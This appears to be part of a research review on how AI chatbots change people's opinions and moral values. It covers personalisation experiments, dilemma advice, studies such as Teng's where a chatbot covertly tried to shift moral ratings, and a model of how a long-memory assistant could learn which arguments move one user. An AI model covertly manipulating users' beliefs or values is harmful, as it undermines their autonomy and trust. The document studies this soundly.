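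Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of personalisation. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) gives the difference in odds as 48.7%, with a margin of error from −2.9% to 127.6%. The original article had reported a significant difference because of a calculation error. Suppose 50 people in 100 would reach a certain level of agreement after debating GPT-4 without the facts. With the facts, the estimate would be about 60, but anything from 49 to 69 would be consistent with the data.

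Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage from personalisation. In a large randomised experiment, GPT-4 wrote political messages on the spot for individual participants, using their demographic attributes. These messages were persuasive, but no more persuasive than GPT-4's untargeted ones. Using more attributes or different ones didn't help.

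The 2025 experiments tried three methods. The first gave the model the user's initial rating of the policy and their written explanation for it. The second trained models on conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further facts, including the person's party, political knowledge, trust in AI and how much the issue mattered to them. The third gave the same details to the reward model that chose among candidate replies. The average gain was 0.43 points, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

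| Experiments | What the model knew | Comparison | Outcome | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT adverts and speeches | One personality trait or moral concern | Mostly messages written for other kinds of people | Ratings of the message, stated willingness to pay | 20 of 33 tests significant |
| GPT-4 debates | Six basic facts | GPT-4 without the facts | Agreement from 1 to 5 | Odds 48.7% higher, not significant |
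| GPT-4 political messages | Demographic attributes | GPT-4's untargeted messages | Support for a political position | No advantage found |
| 2025 conversations | Initial rating and reasons, sometimes nine further facts | The same models without the information | Support for a policy from 0 to 100 | +0.43 points |

All four measured reactions soon after the message or conversation. None measured whether anyone's values had changed.

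### Why the results differ

People may like a message without changing their minds. The studies of adverts and speeches mostly asked participants how persuasive a message was, or whether it had made them more interested. When each participant saw only one message per topic, people still rated the matching messages as more effective, but matching had no detectable effect on how much they would pay or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of AI persuasion that adapts to bodily signals, treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes for this reason. It cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they gave to charity.

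The comparison group matters just as much. Most of the tests of adverts and speeches compared a message written for people like the reader with messages written for others. Any gap between them could arise because the matched message works better than a generic one, or because the mismatched message works worse. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one of the studies. A system that tailors its messages to a mistaken profile of Anna could therefore persuade her less than one with no information about her.

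Confusion about comparison groups also appears elsewhere in the literature. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive. Its experiment personalises every model's messages, so it can't measure what personalisation contributes. Only one study in Hölbling and colleagues' review explicitly used personalisation, so it is too early to speak of a consensus.

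The comparison in the 2025 experiments was unusually demanding because the model without personal information could still respond to what people told it, for example if Anna brought up her parents' heating bill. The 0.43 points measure the added effect of giving the model such information in advance, beyond whatever it learned during the conversation.

The length of the AI's messages could also affect how much personalisation adds. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument in advance might have been quite valuable. A model that can make 25 claims in a conversation can try several lines of argument and see which one gets a response. This is only a conjecture, but an experiment could test it by varying message length and personal information separately.

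More information helps only if the model uses it well. The advert researchers gave ChatGPT just one trait per person because, in early trials, it responded to fuller profiles by adding a bit of text for each trait instead of combining them. Newer models are probably better at this. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their null result doesn't prove AI personalisation ineffective, and suggest that it may be a lower bound on its effect.

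Chance also explains some of the disagreement. The debates compared GPT-4 with and without personal facts, with about 150 people in each group. By a standard rule of thumb, a 48.7% rise in odds is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, or 5 to 6 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The margin of error runs from just below zero to about 11 points, which includes the 2025 estimate of 0.43 points. The two results are therefore compatible, but the 2025 estimate is much more precise, so half a point is the better guide to how much personalisation changes opinions about policy after one conversation.

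### How large the gain could become

Suppose a system is choosing among several arguments to persuade Anna to support a carbon tax. Some arguments work better than others on nearly everyone, and the system can choose those without knowing anything about her. Personalisation can help only to the extent that some arguments work better or worse on Anna than their average effect and her general openness to persuasion would suggest.

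Let s be the standard deviation of this remaining variation, in points, and let r be the correlation between the system's predictions and the true effects. A correlation of 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect prediction. If the system scores an argument z standard deviations above its average prediction, the argument will on average do r × s × z points better than expected. The system chooses the argument with the highest z, much as the reward model chose among candidate replies. For k independent scores on a bell curve, the expected value of the highest, E(k), is 1.54 for 10 arguments and 2.51 for 100. So:

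expected gain = r × s × E(k)

With r = 0.3, s = 2 and k = 10, the gain is 0.3 × 2 × 1.54, or about 0.9 points. These inputs are illustrative, not measured. The table keeps s at 2 points and varies r and k.

| Correlation r | Gain with 10 arguments (points) | Gain with 100 arguments (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 |

Doubling the accuracy of prediction doubles the gain, while multiplying the number of arguments by ten increases it by only about 60%. Even 60% is an overestimate, because many of the 100 arguments would be variations on a few.

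The formula also helps interpret the 2025 result. With ten arguments, a gain of 0.43 points implies that r × s is about 0.28. (The comparison is rough, since only one of the three methods chose among candidates, and it had 12 or 20.) It could be that s is 2 points and r is only 0.14, which would mean that people differ a lot in what persuades them but the system predicts those differences badly. Perfect prediction would then raise the gain to 3.1 points. Or s could be 0.5 points and r 0.56, which would mean that the system already predicts fairly well but people differ little, so even perfect prediction could not raise the gain above 0.8 points.

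Hackenburg and Margetts offer two possible explanations for their null result. The most persuasive case for a policy may rest on features of the issue that appeal to nearly everyone, which would make s small. Or GPT-4 may have poorly understood what particular groups believe and value, which would make r small. Neither explanation can be ruled out, because researchers disagree about how much people differ in their response to the same message. Which explanation is right matters for forecasts, because better models and more data can raise r but not s.

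A long memory is the most obvious way to raise r. Suppose s is 2 points again, and a single reading of how far an argument moved Anna has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, because her answers vary from day to day. If the system has tried a type of argument on her n times, the correlation between its average reading and the true effect is:

r = s ÷ √(s² + 10² ÷ n)

After one trial r is about 0.2, after ten it is 0.53, and after 25 it is 0.71. With ten types of argument to choose from, the expected gain rises from 0.6 points after one trial of each to 2.2 points after 25. The larger gain takes 250 trials, far too many for a ten-minute experiment but easily possible for an assistant Anna uses every day for a year.

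These figures are probably optimistic for an ordinary assistant. It doesn't get a rating out of 100 after each argument, and when Anna writes "good point" she may just be polite. An appeal may also be less persuasive the tenth time she hears it, and she may notice the pattern and resent it. But she may also come to trust the assistant over the same period, which could make all its arguments more effective even if it gets no better at choosing them.

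None of the four sets of experiments gave a model a memory of earlier conversations with the same person, so they leave this possibility open. Researchers could learn more without a year-long study by giving thousands of people randomly chosen arguments on the same policy and checking how much the most persuasive argument differs between kinds of people. Repeating this with the same people on many policies would show whether someone who responds to worked examples on rent control also responds to them on carbon taxes. If people respond inconsistently across policies, even a very long memory would be of limited use in choosing arguments.

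## Experiments on moral judgement and moral values

An AI model can change someone's opinion of a carbon tax without changing her moral standards. To find out whether conversation also affects those standards, researchers ask people to judge dilemmas or made-up wrongs before and after they talk with a model. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) both report shifts in moral judgement that were still present two weeks later. The immediate shifts look real, but neither study shows that people adopted new standards. Lyu's comes closer to showing this.

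### Advice on a single dilemma

Early experiments gave people written advice without a conversation. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed one of its answers to Americans who were considering the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

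People's judgements followed the advice in both versions, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority view. Knowing that the advice came from ChatGPT made almost no difference. Afterwards, 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the judgements people said they would have made without it also differed according to the advice they had read, so they seem to have underestimated its influence.

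ChatGPT's advice influenced people's moral judgements even when it came without reasons. For a second experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, removed the arguments from some answers and left only the recommendation. When ChatGPT gave reasons, 70% of people it advised to push the stranger thought that pushing was right, compared with 27% of those it advised against. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%, so removing the reasons made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any way out of it. A recommendation without reasons gives people no principle to adopt, so these changes in judgement are poor evidence that anyone's moral standards changed.

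Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the test in Japan and added a comparison group of 111 people who received no advice. Advice changed judgements in the switch version but had no significant effect in the bridge version, where Krügel and colleagues had found a very strong one. Ikeda's explanation is that advice has less influence on judgements rooted in strong negative emotion, such as horror at pushing someone to their death. The participants analysed in the two studies may also have differed. Krügel and colleagues kept only those who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was (767 of 1,851 in the 2023 study), and these people had probably paid more attention to the advice than most would.

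A longer relationship with the adviser doesn't guarantee a lasting effect. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, 30 cadets changed their answer, and the robot and the human were about equally influential. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed again. About half of the 30 ended up where they had started. Someone who had adopted a new principle would be unlikely to drop it in the same sitting. Some cadets might also have changed their answers just because the researchers asked again. Every cadet received advice, so the experiment had no comparison group to test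 this.

### How process dissociation works

Lyu and colleagues wanted to measure people's general leanings towards deontology and utilitarianism, so they needed more than one dilemma. Deontologists judge an act by moral rules, such as a rule against killing innocent people, while utilitarians judge it by its consequences for everyone's well-being. If Anna comes to accept pushing the stranger, she may care more about saving lives or less about killing, but her answer to that one dilemma is the same either way.

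Process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013, separates these explanations with two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, a harmful act produces the better outcome, so the two schools disagree. In a congruent dilemma, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both schools reject it. Lyu and colleagues used ten of each.

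Let U be the probability that a person decides by consequences, and D the probability that she follows the rule against harm when consequences don't decide the matter. In a congruent dilemma, either principle leads her to reject the act. In an incongruent one, only the rule does. So:

share of congruent acts rejected = U + (1 − U) × D

share of incongruent acts rejected = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second line by (1 − U) gives D. If Anna at first rejects 8 of the 10 congruent acts and 6 of the 10 incongruent ones, U is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and D is 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.75. The table shows three ways she could change.

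| Anna's position | Congruent acts rejected | Incongruent acts rejected | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 8 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Gives more weight to consequences | 9 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Gives more weight to the rule | 10 | 8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Cares less about harm | 6 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Anna accepts more of the incongruent acts if she either gives more weight to consequences or cares less about harm. Researchers can tell these two causes apart only from her answers to the congruent dilemmas.

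### Twenty dilemmas with a moral model

In Lyu's first study, 124 people answered all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a version of GPT-4o that reasoned either from moral rules or from utilitarian principles, and then gave their own judgement. They averaged about 49 exchanges with the model, or two to three per dilemma. Two weeks after that, they answered the same dilemmas alone again. The table gives their average scores, which can be negative because Lyu and colleagues rescaled them.

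| Leaning measured | Model | Before | At once | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.98 means that the average person who had talked with the utilitarian model leaned more utilitarian than about 84% of the other group.

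These figures compare people who talked with opposing models, so each may combine shifts in opposite directions. The first study had no group that didn't talk with an AI, but its results suggest that answering the dilemmas repeatedly doesn't raise the scores by itself. Deontological leaning hardly changed among people who talked with the utilitarian model, and utilitarian leaning didn't rise among those who talked with the rule-based model.

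Lyu and colleagues also conclude that the utilitarian shift lasts longer, because only deontological leaning fell significantly between the second and third surveys. But the two falls, 0.23 and 0.16, are too similar to support that conclusion with about 60 people in each group.

A more serious problem is that participants discussed the same dilemmas that the researchers used to measure change. In the last survey, they could have repeated verdicts they remembered reaching with the model. Process dissociation can't rule this out, because someone who repeats 20 utilitarian verdicts from memory gets the same score as someone who has become a utilitarian. Lyu and colleagues argue that a two-week gap limits the role of memory. It probably does, but vivid stories about harming one person to save others are easy to remember.

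### From dilemmas to policies

Lyu's second study tested whether the shift extended to questions that the models had not discussed. It had 274 American participants, including a control group who answered the dilemmas without AI. Compared with that group, people who talked with the rule-based model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological leaning and 0.75 lower on utilitarian leaning, which had not fallen significantly in the first study. People who talked with the utilitarian model scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on utilitarian leaning and about the same on deontological leaning. The control group makes the immediate effect more convincing, but the study had no follow-up.

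In the same session, participants rated 11 proposed policies from 1 to 7, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and a ban on most private gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based model reduced agreement with ten of them by strengthening people's deontological leaning. The reductions ranged from 0.22 to 0.52 points. The utilitarian model had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

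These are indirect effects, each the product of two numbers. For abortion rights, the rule-based model raised the average deontological score by 0.63. The reported result implies that people who scored one point higher supported the policy by about 0.83 points less (0.63 × 0.83 ≈ 0.52). The first number comes from a randomised comparison, but the second is a correlation and could have other causes. For example, people inclined to answer "no" to anything may reject both harmful acts in dilemmas and new policies. An indirect effect also doesn't establish that the rule-based group ended up less supportive overall than the control group, which a direct comparison would test.

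The range of policies also makes the result harder to interpret, because a stronger attachment to moral rules would not obviously turn someone against both abortion rights and compulsory military service. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people became more worried about breaking a moral rule by acting, and so preferred to leave existing policies alone. That would be a real effect on judgement, but it could be general caution rather than a new moral principle.

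### Stricter and more lenient judgements

Teng and colleagues had 53 people at the University of Hong Kong read about eight everyday wrongs, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each one was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After each event, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud while it replied in text. For four of the events, the chatbot tried to change their moral rating without telling them. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

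The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Among the 26 people in the analysis of stricter arguments, the average rating of those events rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 about two weeks later. Among all 47 who returned for the follow-up, ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. The immediate shifts would be about 16 and 6 points on a 100-point scale. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but neither later change was statistically significant.

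The chatbot pushed every initial rating other than 5 towards the middle of the scale, but repeated ratings tend to drift that way without any persuasion. Suppose Anna would usually rate the teacher's conduct 7, but her answers vary by a point or so from day to day. If she says 8 today, she will probably give a lower rating next time, whatever the chatbot says. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. The average for the neutral conversations could therefore stay flat even if individual ratings drifted, because the rises and falls would cancel out.

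Teng and colleagues checked for drift by splitting the control events into those people initially rated above 5 and those they rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the five-minute conversation, while the ratings the chatbot tried to change did. Drift is therefore unlikely to explain the immediate effect, although the result for leniency was only just significant.

The two-week result is less certain. Between the second and third ratings, scores for control events that had started above 5 fell significantly, while scores the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two sets of events must have narrowed. Their analysis starts from the second rating, and a better test would compare the change from the first rating to the last for both sets. For the stricter direction,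 even the comparison they made was not significant. Some effect may well have lasted, but its size is unclear.

The neutral conversations didn't mention the events, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about an event for five more minutes. A balanced discussion of the same events would have been a better comparison.

Effects on punishment were weak and inconsistent. A combined measure showed a modest shift immediately after the conversations, but none at the follow-up. When the two directions were analysed separately, arguments for harsher punishment increased punishment ratings only at the follow-up, and arguments for leniency had no significant effect at either time. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants hadn't noticed the attempt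 to influence them. That is plausible, but people can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is trying to influence them.

### A new value or a new application

The chatbot's instructions in Teng's study suggest that people were mostly applying standards they already had. To make a judgement more lenient, the chatbot was told to raise matters such as the person's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the harm could be undone. To make it stricter, it was told to point to foreseeable harm or the duties of the person's role. In one event, a manager promoted a relative despite her poor work. If Anna comes to think that the company's owner pressured the manager, she may judge him less harshly but still disapprove of favouritism as much as before.

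The chatbot could also argue for strictness about one event and leniency about another with the same person, depending on her first ratings, so it's hard to see what single new standard she could have learned. If she had come to care less about favouritism itself, she should also have wanted less punishment for it, but the study found little sign of this.

Lyu's models are a better test of value change because each applied one moral outlook to 20 different cases. But a conversation can make a principle more prominent in someone's mind for a while without making it more important to them in general. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values directly and found a short-lived shift of this kind.

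Two hundred Americans each wrote advice for people facing three different real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, they completed a different third of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models were instructed to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text about the dilemma.

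Compared with the readers, people in all three conversation groups shifted towards personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) and away from social ones (conservation and self-transcendence). The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations and had practically disappeared by the next dilemma in the same session. Most of it came from higher ratings for self-enhancement. Self-transcendence fell relative to people's other values, but their actual ratings of it hardly changed, so they don't seem to have become less concerned about others.

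Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting ranking of values from the values active during a particular judgement. Their result gives reason for caution about value questionnaires that people answer straight after a conversation, because scores can move by about half a standard deviation and return almost to normal within half an hour. The cause is uncertain because the conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text. The shift could still matter if someone makes an important decision before it fades.

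A brief effect like this can't by itself explain why Lyu's participants still differed after two weeks. But seeing the same dilemmas again could have reminded them of both the model's arguments and their own verdicts. Lyu's study is therefore good evidence that a model can change how people judge a set of dilemmas for at least two weeks, but only suggestive evidence that it can change the standards they apply elsewhere.

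### A study that could settle the matter

A stronger experiment could keep Lyu's two models and add two comparison groups. One would discuss the dilemmas with a model that presented both sides, and the other would talk about something unrelated. Researchers would then measure change with new dilemmas about different situations, such as a hospital short of beds or a lie that protects a friend. They would also ask what participants believed about the facts of each case, such as how likely the harmful act was to save anyone. The answers would help distinguish four possible effects of the conversations.

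| What the conversation changed | Dilemmas people discussed | New dilemmas soon afterwards | New dilemmas a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of particular verdicts | Shift | Little or no shift | Little or no shift |
| Which principle is prominent | Shift | Shift | Little or no shift |
| Beliefs about the facts | Shift | Shift only where similar facts matter | Same pattern, if the beliefs last |
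| Moral standards | Shift | Shift | Shift, even when beliefs about the facts are the same |

The researchers should also observe choices that cost people money. Suppose Anna promises a £20 bonus to one charity and then learns that another would help far more people with it. A utilitarian would have reason to switch, while someone who puts rules first would have reason to keep the promise. In one version of the test, Anna would lose £2 of her pay if she switched, and in another she would lose it if she kept the promise.

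Questionnaires can't replace measurements of such choices. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign.

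The effects on action came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so many of those who signed were probably acting on views they already held. Measuring behaviour alone therefore wouldn't be enough to detect a change of values either. Researchers would need to measure people's moral leanings before the conversation, then look for choices that went against those leanings and required a sacrifice.

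A one-year follow-up would need many more people than Lyu's study had. In the experiments that compared AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 15% of AI's effect on policy opinions remained after five to ten months. If Lyu's difference of 0.98 standard deviations in utilitarian leaning faded as much, it would shrink to about 0.15. Roughly 700 people in each group would need to complete the final survey to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. People's values might change for other reasons during the year, especially at Anna's age, but random assignment would spread those changes roughly evenly across the groups.

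## Lessons, stories and coaching written for one person

In the experiments so far, the models gave people arguments or verdicts. People also pick up values from lessons, stories and encouragement without hearing anyone argue for those values, and an AI model can now produce all three for one person. Studies show that textbooks and soap operas can change attitudes and behaviour for years. Little is known about how AI tutors and coaches affect values, because trials have mostly measured test scores, health habits and motivation.

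### Influence without an argument

Whoever writes a lesson chooses the facts and the question they are meant to answer. Suppose Anna's AI tutor explains economics mainly through examples of how each policy affects total output. Another tutor could teach the same theory with equally accurate examples of who gains and who loses. Neither tutor tells her whether growth matters more than fairness, but after a year with the first, she may be in the habit of asking how a policy affects output before asking who gains and who loses.

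She can compare herself with the characters in a story. If the ones she likes all leave home for work and flourish, leaving may come to look normal and admirable, even if no character argues for it. She may also learn what other people would think of her for leaving, which can affect what she does even if her own view stays the same.

A coach helps a client commit to a goal and then reinforces it. In motivational interviewing, a counselling method from the 1980s, the counsellor asks open questions, reflects back what the client says and tries to draw out the client's own reasons for changing. According to *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), counsellors avoid confrontation and persuasion because these can make people defensive.

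Suppose Anna says that she would miss her parents if she moved away but would hate to give up her work. The coach could reply "Your work matters a lot to you" or "You'd miss your parents a lot." Both are accurate, and Anna will probably say more about whichever one she hears. If she then sets a goal and the coach praises each step towards it, she may come to value that goal more because she wants to be consistent. The self-persuasion experiments mentioned earlier, which led people to value benevolence more for up to a month, relied on a similar process.

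### A new textbook in China

Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced a new high-school politics course. The education ministry had written in 2001 that schooling should give students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". Each province switched in a single year, and only for students entering high school, so students one year apart could use different textbooks for three years.

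Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this to measure the effect of the course in *Curriculum and Ideology*. They surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University, up to four years after the students left school. Suppose average trust in officials rises from 3.0 to 3.3 from one year group to the next in a province that switched, and from 3.0 to 3.1 between the same year groups in a province that didn't. The estimated effect of the course is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The subtraction removes lasting differences between provinces as well as any national trend.

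Students who took the new course trusted government officials more and thought bribery was less common. They saw China as more democratic, but were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets. These shifts were about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general didn't change, which suggests that the textbooks' content caused the shifts.

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people who would not otherwise hold a view but adopt it because of the course. If 40 students in 100 would have held a view anyway and 45 hold it after the course, the rate is 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%. The median rate across their questions was also about 8%. They cite estimates of 3% to 8% for Fox News's effect on American viewers.

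A single conversation with an AI can at first change opinions more than the Chinese course did. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect on opinions was about 0.5 standard deviations at first and 0.08 after five to ten months, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. The course's effect was larger than this later effect, and it was similar among students who had left school recently and those who had left earlier. The comparison is rough because the questions and countries differ, but it suggests that years of lessons have more lasting effects than one conversation.

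The evidence that the course changed values is weaker. Most of the questions measured beliefs about officials and attitudes to institutions. The government also wanted students to feel a stronger national identity and give the environment more priority, aims that are closer to values. Students' sense of national identity moved slightly in the intended direction and their concern for the environment moved slightly the other way, but neither change was statistically significant. The textbooks gave the environment little emphasis, which may explain why the course didn't increase concern for it. Some behaviour did change, as students who took the new course were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds.

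Only 18.6% of the students who received the survey answered it. Cantoni and colleagues later questioned 347 students who hadn't answered, and the effects had the same direction on 8 of 12 measures. Peking University students are also unusual. They study hard, which could make a textbook more influential, but they have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which could make it less so.

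### Soap operas in Brazil and Rwanda

LSE's *Fighting poverty with soap operas* (2015) explains that Albert Bandura and Miguel Sabido pioneered educational soap operas, which use drama and humour to draw viewers into the characters' lives. Brazil's commercial soap operas, or novelas, showed very small families, though they were not part of any campaign for smaller families. In the Globo network's popular novelas from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had only one. Brazil's fertility rate was 6.3 children per woman in 1960 and still 2.9 in 1991.

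Globo's signal reached different parts of the country in different years. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, used these differences in timing to estimate how Globo affected births. Women in areas with the signal were 0.5 percentage points, or 5%, less likely to give birth in a given year. If that held on average from age 15 to 44, it would mean about 0.15 fewer children per woman. The effect was about the same as that of 1.6 extra years of schooling. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) reports that it could account for about 7% of the overall fall in fertility.

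Several findings suggest that the novelas themselves mattered, and not only television. In areas with the signal, the 20 most popular baby names had a 33% chance of including a leading character's name from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. The effect on births was larger for women close in age to the main female characters. In an earlier version of the study, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) found no decline in births before Globo arrived. They also found no significant effect from a rival network that showed imported programmes, though a second channel may have changed people's evenings less than the first did.

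The census recorded births but not what women wanted. Some viewers may have come to value independence more or motherhood less. Others may have wanted a better life all along and learned from the novelas that small families were a way to get it. Births fell most in the years after novelas about people rising in society aired, which fits both explanations.

Radio helped to incite the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Ten years later, the organisation LaBenevolencija produced *New Dawn*, a radio drama about two communities in conflict, including a storyline in which a couple from opposite sides start a youth movement for peace. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) randomly assigned 12 Rwandan communities to hear either this drama or one about health. About 40 adults in each community met monthly for a year and listened together to four 20-minute episodes each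 time. Researchers then interviewed them about their views.

The drama hardly changed what listeners believed. They were no more likely than the other group to think that violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it. But it changed their answers about social norms. Someone with a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within their own group would have had about a 40% chance after a year of *New Dawn*. Listeners were also more likely to think that people should speak up when they disagree.

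Their behaviour changed in the same way. At the end of the year, each community received a stereo to share, and the first person to speak often proposed handing it to the local authority. The six communities that had heard *New Dawn* raised seven objections to this in total, compared with one from the six that had heard the health drama.

Paluck concludes that campaigns against prejudice may do better to target norms than personal beliefs, but the study's questions don't fully separate the two. Most of the belief questions were about facts, such as how violence starts. Several of the norm questions were about what people should do, or what advice they gave their own children, so a change in the answers could be a change in personal standards. The drama showed no effect on answers to the most direct question about how things are, which was whether there was mistrust in the community. It may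 therefore have changed values more than the usual summary of the study suggests. But people's view of bystanders is a moral belief, and it didn't change. Listeners may also have been reporting what they thought their neighbours now approved of.

### Stories for a single reader

An AI model could write Anna a serial whose heroine is her age, comes from a town like hers and faces a similar choice about work. The Brazilian results suggest that these similarities help. But Paluck cites experiments in which stories that overlapped heavily with readers' own lives influenced them less, because they read those stories more critically. Many of the Rwandan listeners disputed the message that violence doesn't come suddenly. They agreed that tension had built up beforehand but remembered the genocide itself as a surprise. Anna may therefore be influenced most by a heroine who is like her in age and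 ambition but has a different life.

A private story also has no shared audience. The Rwandan listeners heard the drama together, laughed and called out at the same moments, and spent much of the time afterwards discussing it. Each could see that the neighbours had heard the same message and liked it. Paluck thinks this was probably essential to the change in norms, though the experiment didn't include people who listened alone. Anna would learn little from her serial about what her friends approve of. If Paluck is right, a story for one reader could have less influence than a broadcast, even if it suits that reader better.

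A model could also play Anna at 45 and answer her questions. This combines a story with a coach, and may help her take her future seriously when she decides whether to save money or stop smoking. But someone has to choose what the older Anna is like. If she is proud of her career and rarely mentions her parents, the conversation favours one answer to a question the real Anna hasn't settled. Showing her several possible lives would make this choice easier to see.

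### AI tutors and time spent learning

An AI tutor could change a student's values only if she spent enough time with it. Two trials differed greatly in how much students used their tutors. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one in Sierra Leone, where teachers built lessons around Google's Gemini model. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) describes the other in Tennessee, where students who were behind in maths could consult an AI tutor called Khanmigo during daily practice on Khan Academy, an online learning site.

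| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Schools and length | 12 schools, eight weeks | 18 schools, two years |
| How students used the tutor | In pairs, on tasks their teacher set | Mostly when they chose to ask for help |
| Amount of use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | Median student sent messages on a third of practice days |
| Effect on maths scores | 0.26 standard deviations | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year |

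Both trials measured learning in mathematics. Neither measured values, or moral and political attitudes.

Nearly all the Tennessee students tried Khanmigo, but the median student asked it for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were about what other research predicts for the same practice without AI, so the tutor may have added very little. Low use is common elsewhere too. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which students were supposed to complete two half-hour sessions but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

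The Sierra Leone result shows what can happen when teachers organise the work, but it doesn't prove that more hours of AI produce more learning. Google and Fab AI report a gain of 0.016 standard deviations per hour of use, which is close to the overall effect divided by the average of 15 hours. That calculation assumes that every hour helps equally. The margin of error for the overall effect is also wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. The two trials differed in much besides use, including the supply of qualified teachers and the lessons that the comparison groups received.

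Still, students won't absorb much from a tutor they ignore. The Chinese students studied their textbook for three years because they had an exam to pass. An AI tutor is more likely to have a similar influence if it is part of compulsory lessons than if students have to click a button to use it, unless a student seeks it out, as Anna did. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice.

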